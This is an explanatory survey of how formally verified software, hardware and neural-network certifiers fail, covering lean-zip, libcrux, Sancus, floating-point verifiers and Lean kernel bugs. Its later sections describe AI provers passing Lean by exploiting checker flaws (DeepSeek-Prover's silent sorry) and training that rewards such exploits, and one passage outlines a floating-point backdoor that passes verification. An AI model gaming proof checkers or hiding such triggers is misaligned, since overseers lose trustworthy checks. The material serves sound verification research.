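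Anyone who compresses less than a gibibyte of data with lean-zip and then decompresses it gets the original back. In slides from June 2026, the Lean project (2026) shows a later form of the theorem that lets the caller choose the size limit. This replaces a fixed assumption with a variable, as in the version of the traffic-light theorem that covers any speed.

The theorem covers decompression only when the input came from lean-zip's own compressor, so it doesn't apply to files that are damaged or made by an attacker. It would also be true if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged, so it takes other theorems to show that lean-zip follows the zlib format. The theorem also doesn't limit the time or memory that either function uses.

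*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes an attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026. Its author removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent testing the code wouldn't learn it was verified and give up. The agent, a Claude model, ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 malicious files by hand. In 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but the testing found two other faults.

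The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every Lean program as it runs. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory. On a 64-bit machine, sums wrap around at 2⁶⁴, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime requests only 23 bytes. A program that then reads a file into this array writes past its end. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this by giving a false size for its contents. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. It is the same kind of mistake as the one in the binary search, but it was in the trusted computing base of every compiled Lean program that uses such arrays.

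The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. This code read a size from the archive's header and tried to reserve that much memory without checking it against the actual size of the file. A tiny file whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore crashed the program. Nobody had proved anything about this part. Yet the post describes the code left after the theorems were removed as "purely the verified code", so even someone who had set out to test a verified program misjudged at first how much of it was verified.

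The absence of memory errors is impressive, but it isn't clear that the theorems explain it. Lean's type system rules out many memory errors even in programs without proofs, and the agent, which didn't know about the proofs, attributed the result to the language. Measuring what the proofs added would require fuzzing an unproved Lean version of zlib in the same way.

### The dispute over libcrux

Cryspen, a company that develops verified cryptographic software, publishes a Rust library called libcrux. It includes ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, a standard method for signing messages. Both are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Cryspen also maintains hpke-rs, a library for encrypting messages to the holder of a public key.

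*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries. It uses the term "verification boundary" for the line between code with machine-checked proofs and code that people trust without them. By Kobeissi's count, nine of the vulnerabilities were in unverified code and four were inside the boundary, in specifications and proofs. Some of his pages call Cryspen "CE Labs". For example, *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), from his firm Symbolic Software, also appears as *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*.

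One of the nine, a byte-order mistake, affected people directly by causing decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) explains several others. hpke-rs numbers the messages it encrypts and uses the number to make a nonce, a value that must never occur twice with the same key. The standard requires a check that the number stays below 2⁹⁶ − 1, but hpke-rs stored it in 32 bits, which cannot hold a number that large, so the check always passed. After about 4.3 billion messages, the number returned to 0 and the nonces began to repeat, which can allow an attacker to read messages. Programmers would not have seen this while testing, even with enough messages, because Rust's debug builds stop with an error when a sum is too large, whereas release builds wrap around. Cryspen has since changed the counter to 64 bits,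 and its advisory, copied in the vulnerability database GCVE, credits Kobeissi with the first report.

In another case, a verified decryption function correctly returned an error when someone had tampered with a message, but the unverified code that called it treated the error as fatal, so one malformed message could crash the program. The source file already contained a line that handled the error correctly, but somebody had commented it out.

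The four faults inside the boundary are of a different kind. ML-KEM shortens numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits and later expands them again. To expand x, one has to calculate 3329 × x / 2ᵈ and round to the nearest whole number. A program that only has division without fractions can do this by first adding half the divisor, which is 2ᵈ⁻¹. Cryspen's specification added 1,664 instead. That is the right number for the shortening step, where the divisor is 3,329. With d = 1, the results are:

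| x | Cryspen's specification | The standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0 + 1664) / 2 = 832 | (0 + 1) / 2 = 0 |
| 1 | (3329 + 1664) / 2 = 2496 | (3329 + 1) / 2 = 1665 |

A second fault in the ML-KEM specification was a missing conversion between two ways of writing a polynomial, so the specification added values in different forms. The Rust code was correct in both cases. The third fault was a lemma stating that a function for reading 12-bit numbers returns only numbers that fit in a single bit. The last was an incorrect specification of multiplication in ML-DSA, which other proofs relied on.

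A proof checker should have caught these mismatches, since no sound proof can show that a correct function meets a specification that gives different results. An attempt to complete the proofs for the two ML-KEM specifications would have failed and exposed the mistake, although Symbolic Software argues that completed proofs would have shown the code correct "against the wrong mathematical definition". The faults survived because the build settings made the checker accept these modules without checking them. By default, the build skipped a list of slow modules that included the one with the false lemma, although Cryspen's table of verification results marked that module as fully verified.

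### Cryspen's reply

A week after the first post, Cryspen co-founder Karthikeyan Bhargavan responded with *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He concedes that verified libraries have bugs, that not all of libcrux is verified, and that the company was rewriting its documentation to be more precise. He takes responsibility for a fault that made libcrux give wrong results on certain ARM machines. The fault was in substitute code for a processor instruction, which never ran on the machines he had tested. He also reports that developers twice found errors in the specifications of HACL*, an older verified library he worked on, and had to change both code and proofs.

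But Bhargavan disputes that the proofs failed, writing that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software published the first three faults inside the boundary the same day, in response to that sentence. Whether they refute it depends on what counts as verified code. Nobody has shown that any of the four faults made the running program give a wrong result, but a user who saw the module in Cryspen's table would have assumed that a machine had checked its proofs. Bhargavan also wrote that every change to the code must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it. According to Symbolic Software, none of the project's automated checks ever switched on the slow modules. Both statements can be true if Bhargavan means the verification run that skips those modules.

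Both sides have a commercial interest. Symbolic Software sells audits, and in May 2026 it released a competitor to hpke-rs. That matters little for the specification faults, because they are in public files and anyone can repeat the arithmetic. It matters more for the broader charge that verification serves as marketing. Kobeissi's comparison with Amazon's verified cryptographic library found the same types of failure there, but the projects differed in how clearly they documented the boundary of their verification and whether they ran their proofs routinely. Bhargavan said in a 2025 talk, *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, that Cryspen's work on the proofs had revealed a timing leak that was also present in widely used unverified versions of the same algorithm.

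### Between the Rust code and its model

Bhargavan had said he would be interested to hear about bugs that Cryspen's tools introduced. Two months later, Kobeissi's *Verification Facade* (2026) examined hax, which translates Cryspen's Rust code into F*, the language of the proofs. The proofs are about the translation, so they apply to the Rust program only if the two behave the same way. Kobeissi wrote five small cryptographic programs whose proofs cover less than they seem to. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) goes through each program.

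One program is supposed to clear a certain bit of a secret key but sets it instead. The next line tells hax to assume that the bit is clear, which does nothing in Rust but gives F* a premise that contradicts the line before. F* then accepts every later claim in the function, just as any claim followed from the delivery robot's contradictory premises.

Another program implements the cipher ChaCha20, which repeatedly rotates the bits of a number by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. The library that comes with hax declares that a rotation takes a 32-bit number and returns a 32-bit number, but doesn't specify which number it returns. F* would therefore also accept rotations by 15, 11, 7 and 6 places. Running the program against the cipher's published test values would expose that mistake, which the proof misses.

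A third program exploits the way hax models addition. hax models a sum too large for its integer type as an error that stops the program, which is true of Rust's debug builds but not of release builds. The same difference in overflow handling made the message counter in hpke-rs behave differently in the two kinds of build.

F* accepted these three programs in full. It rejected the other two because of an unrelated limitation, but Symbolic Software notes that projects usually tell F* to accept such modules without a full check. Both rejected programs contain a kind of loop that hax, by default, translates so that nothing can be proved about the result. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use such loops to discard unsuitable random numbers, and the security of ML-DSA signatures depends on it.

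Kobeissi built these programs to demonstrate the gaps, so they don't show that libcrux contains such faults. Symbolic Software also confirmed that hax works as claimed for loops with a fixed number of passes and arithmetic with explicit bounds. In those cases, F* requires a real proof that no sum is too large, and rejects a function whose return value violates its specification.

### Where the faults were, and how many remain

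In the table below, code counts as proved if it came from a verified source. The CompCert row omits a handful of crashes because Yang and colleagues don't say which part of the compiler caused them.

| Software | Proved code | Specifications, models and proofs | Unproved code and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert (Yang and colleagues) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar (Fonseca and colleagues) | 1 | 2 | 13 |
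| lean-zip (kirancodes.me) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs (Kobeissi) | 0 | 4 | 9 |

Fonseca and colleagues found all their bugs where proved and unproved parts meet. The components there typically have a few hundred lines, while each system has at least 20,000 lines of code and proof, so the amount of unproved code doesn't explain the pattern. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim-layer bugs. Someone with a week to review a verified system therefore has good reason to start with the specification and the code around the proofs.

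It is harder to say how much better verified software is than other software. Fonseca and colleagues also went through a year of bug reports for four widely used distributed systems without proofs, and counted 555 bugs. Twelve were in the protocols, with at least one in every system. They warn against comparing the 555 with the 16 bugs in the verified systems, because the unverified systems had far more features and users, and because users reported the 555 while the researchers had to search for the 16. The contrast in protocol bugs is more informative, but it has the same weakness. Jones (2017) objected in a message to a system-safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, that the fair comparison is with systems on which people had spent the same resources using other techniques. None of these studies makes that comparison.

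Antithesis, a company that sells automated testing, published tests in 2026 of several implementations of Raft, a protocol by which servers agree on a common log. Programmers had written these implementations by hand from Raft's formal specification. Antithesis thinks there would be many times more bugs without a specification. It attributes the problems it found to the step from specification to code, where the result is only as solid as "the implementors' assumptions". Antithesis has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion is consistent with the results for Verdi, which also implements Raft. Verdi's proof covers that step, and Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in Verdi. The bugs they found were in how the code interacts with the network and the disk and how it handles memory limits.

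No bug hunt can show how many faults are left. Fuzzers don't sample from real use, and an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. If the 106 million inputs to lean-zip had been a random sample of what the program will meet in use, they would have shown with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 3 in 100 million inputs cause a memory error in its own code. Random testing would also be likely to miss rare faults. The addition in Lean's runtime wraps around only for the 24 largest of the 2⁶⁴ possible sizes, and the chance that 106 million randomly picked sizes would include one of them is about 1 in 7 billion. Testers find such faults because they know to try extreme values, and they could miss one that depends on an equally rare value in the middle of the range.

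## Tests of proofs against real hardware and arithmetic

The searches for bugs in verified software mostly assumed, as the proofs did, that the processor behaves as expected. A proof about a running program relies on a hardware model, which describes how each instruction changes the memory and the registers (small stores inside the processor). Attackers have exploited effects in real processors that such models leave out.

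### Sentences that hardware makes false

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that program A cannot change the data of program B, which runs on the same machine. In outline, the proof is:

1. The processor blocks every attempt by A to write to B's memory.
2. A memory cell changes only when a program writes to it.
3. Therefore A cannot change B's data.

Rowhammer makes sentence 2 false, because A can use it to flip bits in a neighbouring row of memory that belongs to B. Sentence 1 is still true, so an engineer who reviews the access checks will find nothing wrong with them.

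A proof about secrecy might contain the sentence "if i is outside the array, the program does not load a[i]". Under the rules of the C language, this is true of a program that checks i first. It is false of a processor vulnerable to Spectre, which may load a[i] before the check has finished. If the check fails, the processor discards the result, but the data it fetched stay in the cache and affect how long later memory accesses take. Engineers can add this early loading to their models, but Murray and van Oorschot point out that the models may need some other exotic processor feature a year later.

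A hardware model can also be more definite than the hardware. For example, the ARM model behind Khakpour and colleagues' isolation proof makes two assumptions that no chip maker has promised to meet. It represents every "UNKNOWN" result by the same constant. It also treats "UNPREDICTABLE" behaviour, which ARM's manual leaves to chip makers for certain instructions, much like an error, with no specified effect.

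This model represents an UNKNOWN result as a constant, so one could almost certainly prove that an instruction with such a result gives the same value every time, though on a real chip the value may vary. Murray and van Oorschot suggest that a more accurate model would allow any value each time, so a proof would have to cover every possible value.

Testing doesn't settle such cases. Fox and Myreen, who originally wrote the model, had compared it extensively with several ARM processors. Their tests are good evidence about instructions whose behaviour the manual defines, but when the manual leaves a result UNKNOWN, a test shows only what one chip did on that occasion.

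The isolation proof is probably still useful, because the manual also forbids UNKNOWN values from revealing anything the program could not otherwise read. The manual is less clear about leaks through UNPREDICTABLE behaviour. The proof therefore depends on chip makers following a rule that isn't in the model. Like seL4's information-flow proof and nearly all other large proofs of this kind, the proof also leaves out time, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can measure time.

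### A proof about interrupts

The history of Sancus, a research processor for small networked devices, shows what can happen when a proof does take time into account. Sancus protects regions of memory called enclaves. Only an enclave's own code can access its data, and other programs can start that code only at a fixed entry point. The attacker may control everything else on the device, including the operating system.

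Sancus originally switched interrupts off while an enclave was running, so an enclave stuck in a loop could hang the whole device. In *Provably Secure Isolation for Interruptible Enclaved Execution on Small Microprocessors* (2020), Busi, Noorman and colleagues designed a version that allows interrupts. An interrupt, which can occur when a timer runs out, for example, makes the processor leave its current program and run other code, called the handler. Here the attacker controls both the timer and the handler.

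In one of their examples, an enclave compares a user's password with a secret one. If they match, it runs an instruction that takes four clock cycles. If they don't, it runs three instructions that take one, one and two cycles. The totals are equal, so timing the whole run doesn't reveal whether the passwords matched. But an ordinary processor finishes its current instruction before it responds to an interrupt. If a timer interrupt arrives just as the enclave starts either path, the handler starts after four cycles when the password is right and after one when it is wrong. The new design adds idle cycles so that the delay is always the same.

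Busi and colleagues proved full abstraction, which means that if an attacker without interrupts cannot tell two enclaves apart, an attacker with interrupts cannot either. The theorem doesn't show that an enclave keeps its data secret. For example, an enclave that takes longer overall when the password is right leaks information with or without interrupts, and its programmer has to fix that.

Several of the model's assumptions are explicit. Each instruction must take a predictable amount of time, which the model lists in a table. The model has only one enclave and leaves out secure communication and remote attestation, in which a device proves to a distant party what software it contains.

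### Attacks on proved properties

In *Mind the Gap*, two members of that team and a colleague (Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens, 2022) attacked the new Sancus and VRASED, a design for remote attestation. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018) had presented VRASED as the first formally verified design of its kind in *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*. Bognar and colleagues found numerous attacks on the two implementations, each of which violated a proved property. They traced the attacks to mismatches between model and implementation, attacker abilities that the models omitted, and errors of deduction.

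The mismatches in Sancus were these:

| In the model | In the implementation |
|---|---|
| No instruction takes more than 6 cycles | One takes 7 |
| An instruction takes equally long after an interrupt | The first one takes an extra cycle |
| An interrupted enclave can resume only once | It can resume several times |
| A handler cannot restart the enclave it interrupted | It can |
| There is one enclave | There can be several |
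| An enclave cannot access unprotected memory | It can |
| An enclave cannot change how interrupts work | It can |

A single cycle matters because the design adds idle cycles to hide how long an instruction takes. If an instruction takes seven cycles and the padding was designed for six, the delay again depends on which instruction was running. The restriction to one enclave was openly stated, but the processor did not enforce it.

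Some attacks needed an ability that the modelled attacker lacked. Certain devices can access memory without going through the processor. Sancus prevents them from reading an enclave's data, but such a device has to wait whenever the enclave is using the same connection to memory. An attacker who measures the wait learns when the enclave accesses memory. The model's attacker could use a timer and trigger interrupts but had no such device, so an attack like this can succeed even if the model describes the processor perfectly.

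Errors of deduction are faults in the argument itself. Nobody had yet found one in the Sancus proof, so these errors presumably concerned VRASED. At least three later designs (RATA, APEX and PURE) base their security arguments on VRASED's, and Bognar and colleagues warn that the same attacks may work on those designs.

Van Bulck and Piessens had helped write the Sancus proof, which may have helped them find the faults, and both systems are research prototypes. The number of faults is therefore a poor guide to how many other verified hardware has. Bognar and colleagues published patches but described them as ad hoc, because the patches removed the known faults without addressing the causes.

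### Learning a model from the implementation

Bognar and colleagues compared the model with the implementation by hand. Busi, Focardi and Luccio automated the search in *Bridging the Gap* (2024) with ALVIE, a tool that needs no prior model of the processor. The user lists the actions available to the attacker and the enclave. ALVIE runs sequences of these actions, records what happens, and builds a finite-state machine that predicts the outcome of any sequence. It then tries new random sequences, and if a prediction is wrong, it corrects the state machine and tries again.

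ALVIE does this with an enclave's secret set to 0 and with it set to 1, in each case for a basic attacker and for one who can use interrupts. If only the attacker with interrupts can tell the two secrets apart, ALVIE has found a counterexample to full abstraction in the implementation.

If ALVIE finds no difference, the guarantee is statistical. With the settings that Busi and colleagues used, the comparison is right with a probability of at least 96 percent, and the confidence in that bound is also at least 96 percent (0.99⁴). These figures apply only to sequences drawn the way ALVIE draws them and to the actions that the user listed.

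ALVIE rediscovered six of the seven mismatches in the original version of Sancus and confirmed that the patches removed them. It missed the seventh, which involves several enclaves, because it could not yet create more than one. It also found two more mismatches in the patched version. An enclave could reset the whole processor either by breaking the memory rules or by ordering a reset itself. If only one of two secret-dependent paths causes a reset before an interrupt arrives, the attacker can tell which path the enclave took by checking whether the interrupt handler runs.

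ALVIE used a simulator rather than a physical chip. Another tool, Verilator, generates the simulator from Sancus's hardware description. The results therefore assume that Verilator is correct, and they could not have revealed a physical effect like Rowhammer.

### The flaw in the proof

In the model, an enclave that breaks the memory rules causes an exception, which starts a separate handler instead of resetting the processor. *Exceptions Prove the Rule* (Busi, Degano and colleagues, 2024) found that the model was wrong about exceptions, so the obvious repair of making the processor match it would not have been enough. Five of the paper's seven authors had also worked on the original proof.

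Their counterexample is an enclave that tests a secret and then takes one of two paths:

- **Secret is zero:** a 6-cycle instruction attempts a forbidden write.
- **Secret is not zero:** two 1-cycle instructions do nothing, and then a 4-cycle instruction attempts a forbidden write.

Both paths take six cycles and end in the same exception, so an attacker who cannot use interrupts cannot tell them apart. An attacker who can use interrupts schedules one to arrive right after the test. If the secret is not zero, the interrupt arrives during a 1-cycle instruction, and the interrupt handler runs next. If the secret is zero, it arrives during the 6-cycle instruction. When that instruction ends, the exception takes priority over the waiting interrupt, so the exception handler runs instead. The attacker controls both handlers and can see which one ran.

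All of this follows from the model's own rules, so the theorem was false even as a statement about the model. The proof was written on paper, and a proof assistant would not have accepted a proof of a false theorem, which is why Busi and colleagues call for machine-checked proofs. They also confirmed the leak in the hardware description.

Their repair changes the model so that the exception occurs when the forbidden instruction starts, which is immediately after the test on one path and two cycles later on the other. An attacker without interrupts can now tell the paths apart too, so the enclave is no longer a counterexample. The theorem only compares attackers with and without interrupts, so revealing the secret to more attackers can restore it. A programmer who checks an enclave against the attacker without interrupts will now notice this leak.

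### Leaks in checking a tag

Authenticated messages carry a tag, a short code that only someone with the secret key can calculate. The receiver calculates the right tag and compares it with the one that arrived. In *Wait a Cycle*, Van Dijck, Bognar and Van Bulck (2025) found that Sancus's encryption hardware compares tags 16 bits at a time and stops at the first difference. An attacker who measures how long the comparison takes can therefore guess the tag piece by piece. For a 64-bit tag, this takes at most 4 × 65,536 = 262,144 guesses, instead of up to 2⁶⁴. The attacker can then pass off a forged message as genuine, but the attack doesn't let them read encrypted messages.

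This doesn't contradict the theorem about interrupts, because the comparison leaks with or without them. The theorem's model also leaves out the encryption hardware. The repair adds one bit of storage and makes the circuit slightly smaller overall.

VRASED had a similar problem in software. Bognar and colleagues had shown that its comparison of tags stopped early, and its developers replaced it with `secure_memcmp`. Van Dijck and colleagues found that this function also leaks information through its timing. It goes through every byte, but does less work on each one after the first difference. In simulation, it took 60 cycles when the first byte was wrong and 138 when the first five were right. It also takes longer if the wrong byte is too low than if it is too high. An attacker can therefore halve the range of possible values with each guess and find a byte in about eight guesses, instead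 of up to 256.

Even correct source code can leak information once it is compiled. To compare two 64-bit numbers on a 16-bit processor, a current version of GCC generates code that makes several comparisons and stops at the first mismatch. Code from an older compiler that came with Sancus always compares all the bits. LEIA, a protocol for authenticating messages inside cars, has a security proof, but the proof is about the protocol and could not have accounted for the compiler's choice.

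### The order of addition

Hardware also departs from mathematics in its arithmetic. Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits and rounds off the rest. A 64-bit floating-point number keeps 53 digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, but just above that only every second one. If a result falls exactly halfway between two neighbours, the standard rule is to choose the one whose last digit is 0. The sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1 therefore depends on the order:

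| Order | First step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ |
| 2⁵³ + (1 + 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2⁵³ + 2 |

Neural networks consist largely of long sums, and a graphics processor may add the terms in a different order from a CPU. But most tools that verify neural networks treat the network as a function on the real numbers, where the order of addition makes no difference. They typically try to prove robustness, meaning that the network gives the same answer for every input within a distance ε of a given input.

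Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that the difference between exact and floating-point arithmetic lets attackers efficiently find inputs to an already trained network that disprove a verifier's claims of robustness. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks whose actual robustness differed from what the verifier computed. The verifier was "complete", meaning that its method gives exact answers, but only if all the arithmetic is exact.

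A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by calculating an interval, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. Szász (2026) uses the sum above to show why this isn't enough in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, slides on research that includes the 2025 conference paper *No Soundness in the Real World*. Adding from left to right gives an interval from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4, which contains both possible results. Adding the ones first involves no rounding, so both bounds are 2⁵³ + 2. This interval contains the true sum but excludes 2⁵³, the result a computer gets by adding from left to right.

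An attacker can turn this difference into a backdoor. If part of a network calculates the sum and then subtracts 2⁵³, the result is 0 on one machine and 2 on another, and the attacker can use the result to trigger malicious behaviour. Similarly, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Such a network can pass verification and misbehave only on the machines where it is deployed. Szász reports that a verifier that handles every order of addition is being prepared for publication.

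### Ordinary networks and sabotaged ones

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how often rounding matters without a deliberate attack, using a certifier that is formally verified and calculates with exact fractions. The certifier calculates the margin by which the network's score for its chosen class exceeds each other score, and calls the input robust if every margin is greater than L × ε, where L is an upper bound on how much the margin can change per unit of distance. L is usually an overestimate, which leaves slack that might absorb the rounding errors.

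Assuming exact arithmetic doesn't always do visible harm. The certifier's paper stated that its guarantee assumed exact arithmetic in the network. Murray found false certificates for all three networks tested in that paper, but only for distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. The paper's tests used distances of 0.141 to 0.3, and a search through the test images found no false certificates at those distances.

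The results changed when Murray sabotaged the networks. In one that recognises handwritten digits, Murray added a million to every value in the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference. But near a million, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 0.3 and subtracting it again gives 0.3125. The network still classified 98.33 percent of the test images correctly, down from 98.40 percent, and 9,549 of the 10,000 images were still certified as robust. Murray found that 24 of those certificates were false. After the same sabotage, Murray found 204 false certificates in a network for images of clothing and 370 in one for colour photographs. The search could miss some false certificates, so these counts are minimums.

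Whether it is safe to assume exact arithmetic therefore depends partly on where the network came from. The assumption is less risky for a company that trained its own network than for one that downloaded it, but the certifier cannot detect which case applies.

One remedy is to verify the program that actually runs, using tools that follow the rules of floating point. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight such tools on 912 pieces of neural-network code. One of their examples is SoftSign, the function x / (|x| + 1), which should never decrease as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, its value falls from 0.9375 at 15 to about 0.93749994 at about 15.00000286. Adding 1 to the larger input gives a number halfway between two that the computer can store, and the computer rounds it up, which makes the denominator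 slightly too large. On average, the tools gave the right verdict for 11 percent of the examples and a wrong one for 3 percent, so about one verdict in five was wrong.

Murray instead keeps the analysis in real numbers and separately calculates how far rounding could move the network's outputs for every input within ε. The margin must then exceed L × ε by enough to cover this rounding error. The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray showed to be false. It also rejected a few valid certificates, and more for the colour photographs, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss.

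Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier that produced these results is a separate Python program that has not been proved correct. The theory also assumes that the computer running the network rounds according to the usual standard. Some systems instead replace extremely small results with zero, and Murray's extension of the theory to those systems is not machine-checked.

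## Proofs and specifications written or attacked by AI

Murray's certifier gave no false certificates at ordinary distances until Murray sabotaged the networks. Similarly, a proof checker can have a flaw that stays harmless for years because honest users never run into it, until someone starts searching for it. AI systems search very hard, because developers often train them by rewarding any proof that the checker accepts.

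Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one bad proof in a million. A person who submits 100 bad proofs has a chance of about 1 in 10,000 of getting one through. An AI that submits ten million during training will get about ten through, and its chance of getting at least one through is 99.995 percent. Training then rewards whatever the AI did in those cases, so the AI does the same thing more often, whether or not it intends to deceive.

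Some published proofs from DeepSeek-Prover V2, a theorem-proving model, seem to have passed Lean's checks only because they exploited a bug in an old version of Lean. When an automatic search for the next step failed, Lean sometimes filled the gap with `sorry`, the command that accepts a statement without proof, and gave no warning. Wang Jingting noticed in April 2025 that the proofs were invalid. Niels Voss lists the case among earlier ways of fooling Lean in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), a discussion among Lean users.

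People disagree about how serious this concern is. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls it theoretical. He works on Lean and has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in it unless asked to. His observation is compatible with the DeepSeek case, since a model can learn a working trick without looking for bugs.

AI also produces far more than anyone can read. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres, took people about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had produced in 11 days. At the Kepler project's pace, that would have taken 520 work-years. The comparison is rough because AI-written proofs can be wordy. Pruning reduced one AI system's work on sphere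 packing in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000.

### Bugs in the kernel

If a kernel accepts a proof of one false statement, an attacker can use that statement to prove anything, just as the contradictory premises about the delivery robot proved that it would hit the wall. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic, notes that people have already found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. Carneiro recalls that Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel partly because of periodic news of such bugs in Rocq (formerly Coq).

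AI has made bugs in the kernels of proof assistants much easier to find. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reports in *Who Watches the Provers?* that Stérin found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel with Claude's help. In July 2026, the Lean developers fixed two kernel bugs within a week.

Patrick Hulin found the first of these bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file. Mathematicians use them to define notation and automate routine steps, but a malicious one can interfere with Lean itself. The release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) explain that a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could use Hulin's bug to make the kernel accept any theorem. Such a program already had cruder ways to do this, so the bug added little to what attackers could do.

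The second bug was more serious. The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, made with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it.

*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the bug to how Lean's kernel checked definitions of data types. These types can take parameters, as "list of numbers" takes the parameter "numbers". When a definition used one type inside another, the kernel replaced the inner type with an auxiliary one and checked that instead. If the data never used a parameter, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel didn't check what the user had supplied for it. An ill-formed expression there could lead to a proof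 of a contradiction. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary source code, would have rejected the expression, but a program inside the file can send a definition straight to the kernel.

Users who don't want to rely on one kernel can also check a proof with nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. Nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug that made it wrongly accept an expression in Kumar's proof. If two checkers each accept one bad proof in a million for unrelated reasons, a random bad proof has one chance in a trillion of passing both. This estimate doesn't apply when someone who knows both bugs builds a proof to exploit them.

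Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its code for these definitions was ported from the kernel. A second checker therefore adds little if the faulty code in it was copied from the first.

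Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The Lean developers pushed a fix an hour later. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists the fault as a medium-severity security vulnerability.

### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a very short proof that Lean also accepted. The company's staff had found the underlying fault, which this time was not in the kernel, while using GPT-5.6 to experiment with code review.

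Lean has a function that extracts a piece of a text. Its logical definition, which proofs use, says that a one-byte piece starting at an extremely large position is empty, but the compiled version, which the machine runs, returned the whole text. Trail of Bits proved from the definition that the piece was empty, then used the compiled function's output to "prove" that the same piece was not empty. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from this contradiction, as any statement would.

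The proof used the command `native_decide` to rely on the result of compiled code. This command adds an axiom (a statement the kernel accepts without proof), which in effect means that the compiled code is taken to have given the right answer. The kernel correctly checked that Fermat's theorem follows from this axiom. The false assumption was that the compiler and the logical definitions always agree.

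Anyone can find this assumption by typing `#print axioms`, which lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, and Trail of Bits' theorem has a fourth with `native_decide` in its name. The extra axiom is a reason to look more closely at a proof, but it doesn't make the proof wrong. When the AI company Harmonic announced its results on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, its proofs also used `native_decide`. According to Voss, Kim Morrison reviewed each use by hand and concluded that they were fine, but a bit scary.

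### What the other checks can find

Listing the axioms a proof uses doesn't reveal a kernel bug, because a proof that exploits the bug needs no extra axiom. The list can also be wrong. In 2023, Jannis Limperg used a program inside a Lean file to create a proof of a contradiction that `#print axioms` didn't flag.

Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, deals with programs of this kind. Its inputs are a challenge file, in which someone trustworthy has stated the theorem without proving it, and the untrusted solution. It processes the solution in a sandbox and exports the finished proof to a plain data file with nothing executable in it. It then confirms that the exported theorem matches the one in the challenge file, checks the axioms, and has the kernel check the proof again. A malicious program in the solution cannot reach the kernel that does this second check. But if the kernel has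 a bug that exported data can trigger, Comparator will make the same mistake. The release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) confirm that the Collatz bug was of this kind, and advise people who have to deal with malicious proofs to update nanoda too.

| Fault | What reveals it | What misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent `sorry` in DeepSeek's proofs | Axiom listing | Lean's warnings at the time |
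| Kernel bug fixed in Lean 4.32.1 | Comparator | The kernel, if a malicious program runs beside it |
| Collatz bug | An up-to-date nanoda | Axiom listing, Comparator with only Lean's kernel, the older nanoda |
| Compiler mismatch in the Fermat proof | Axiom listing | An ordinary build |
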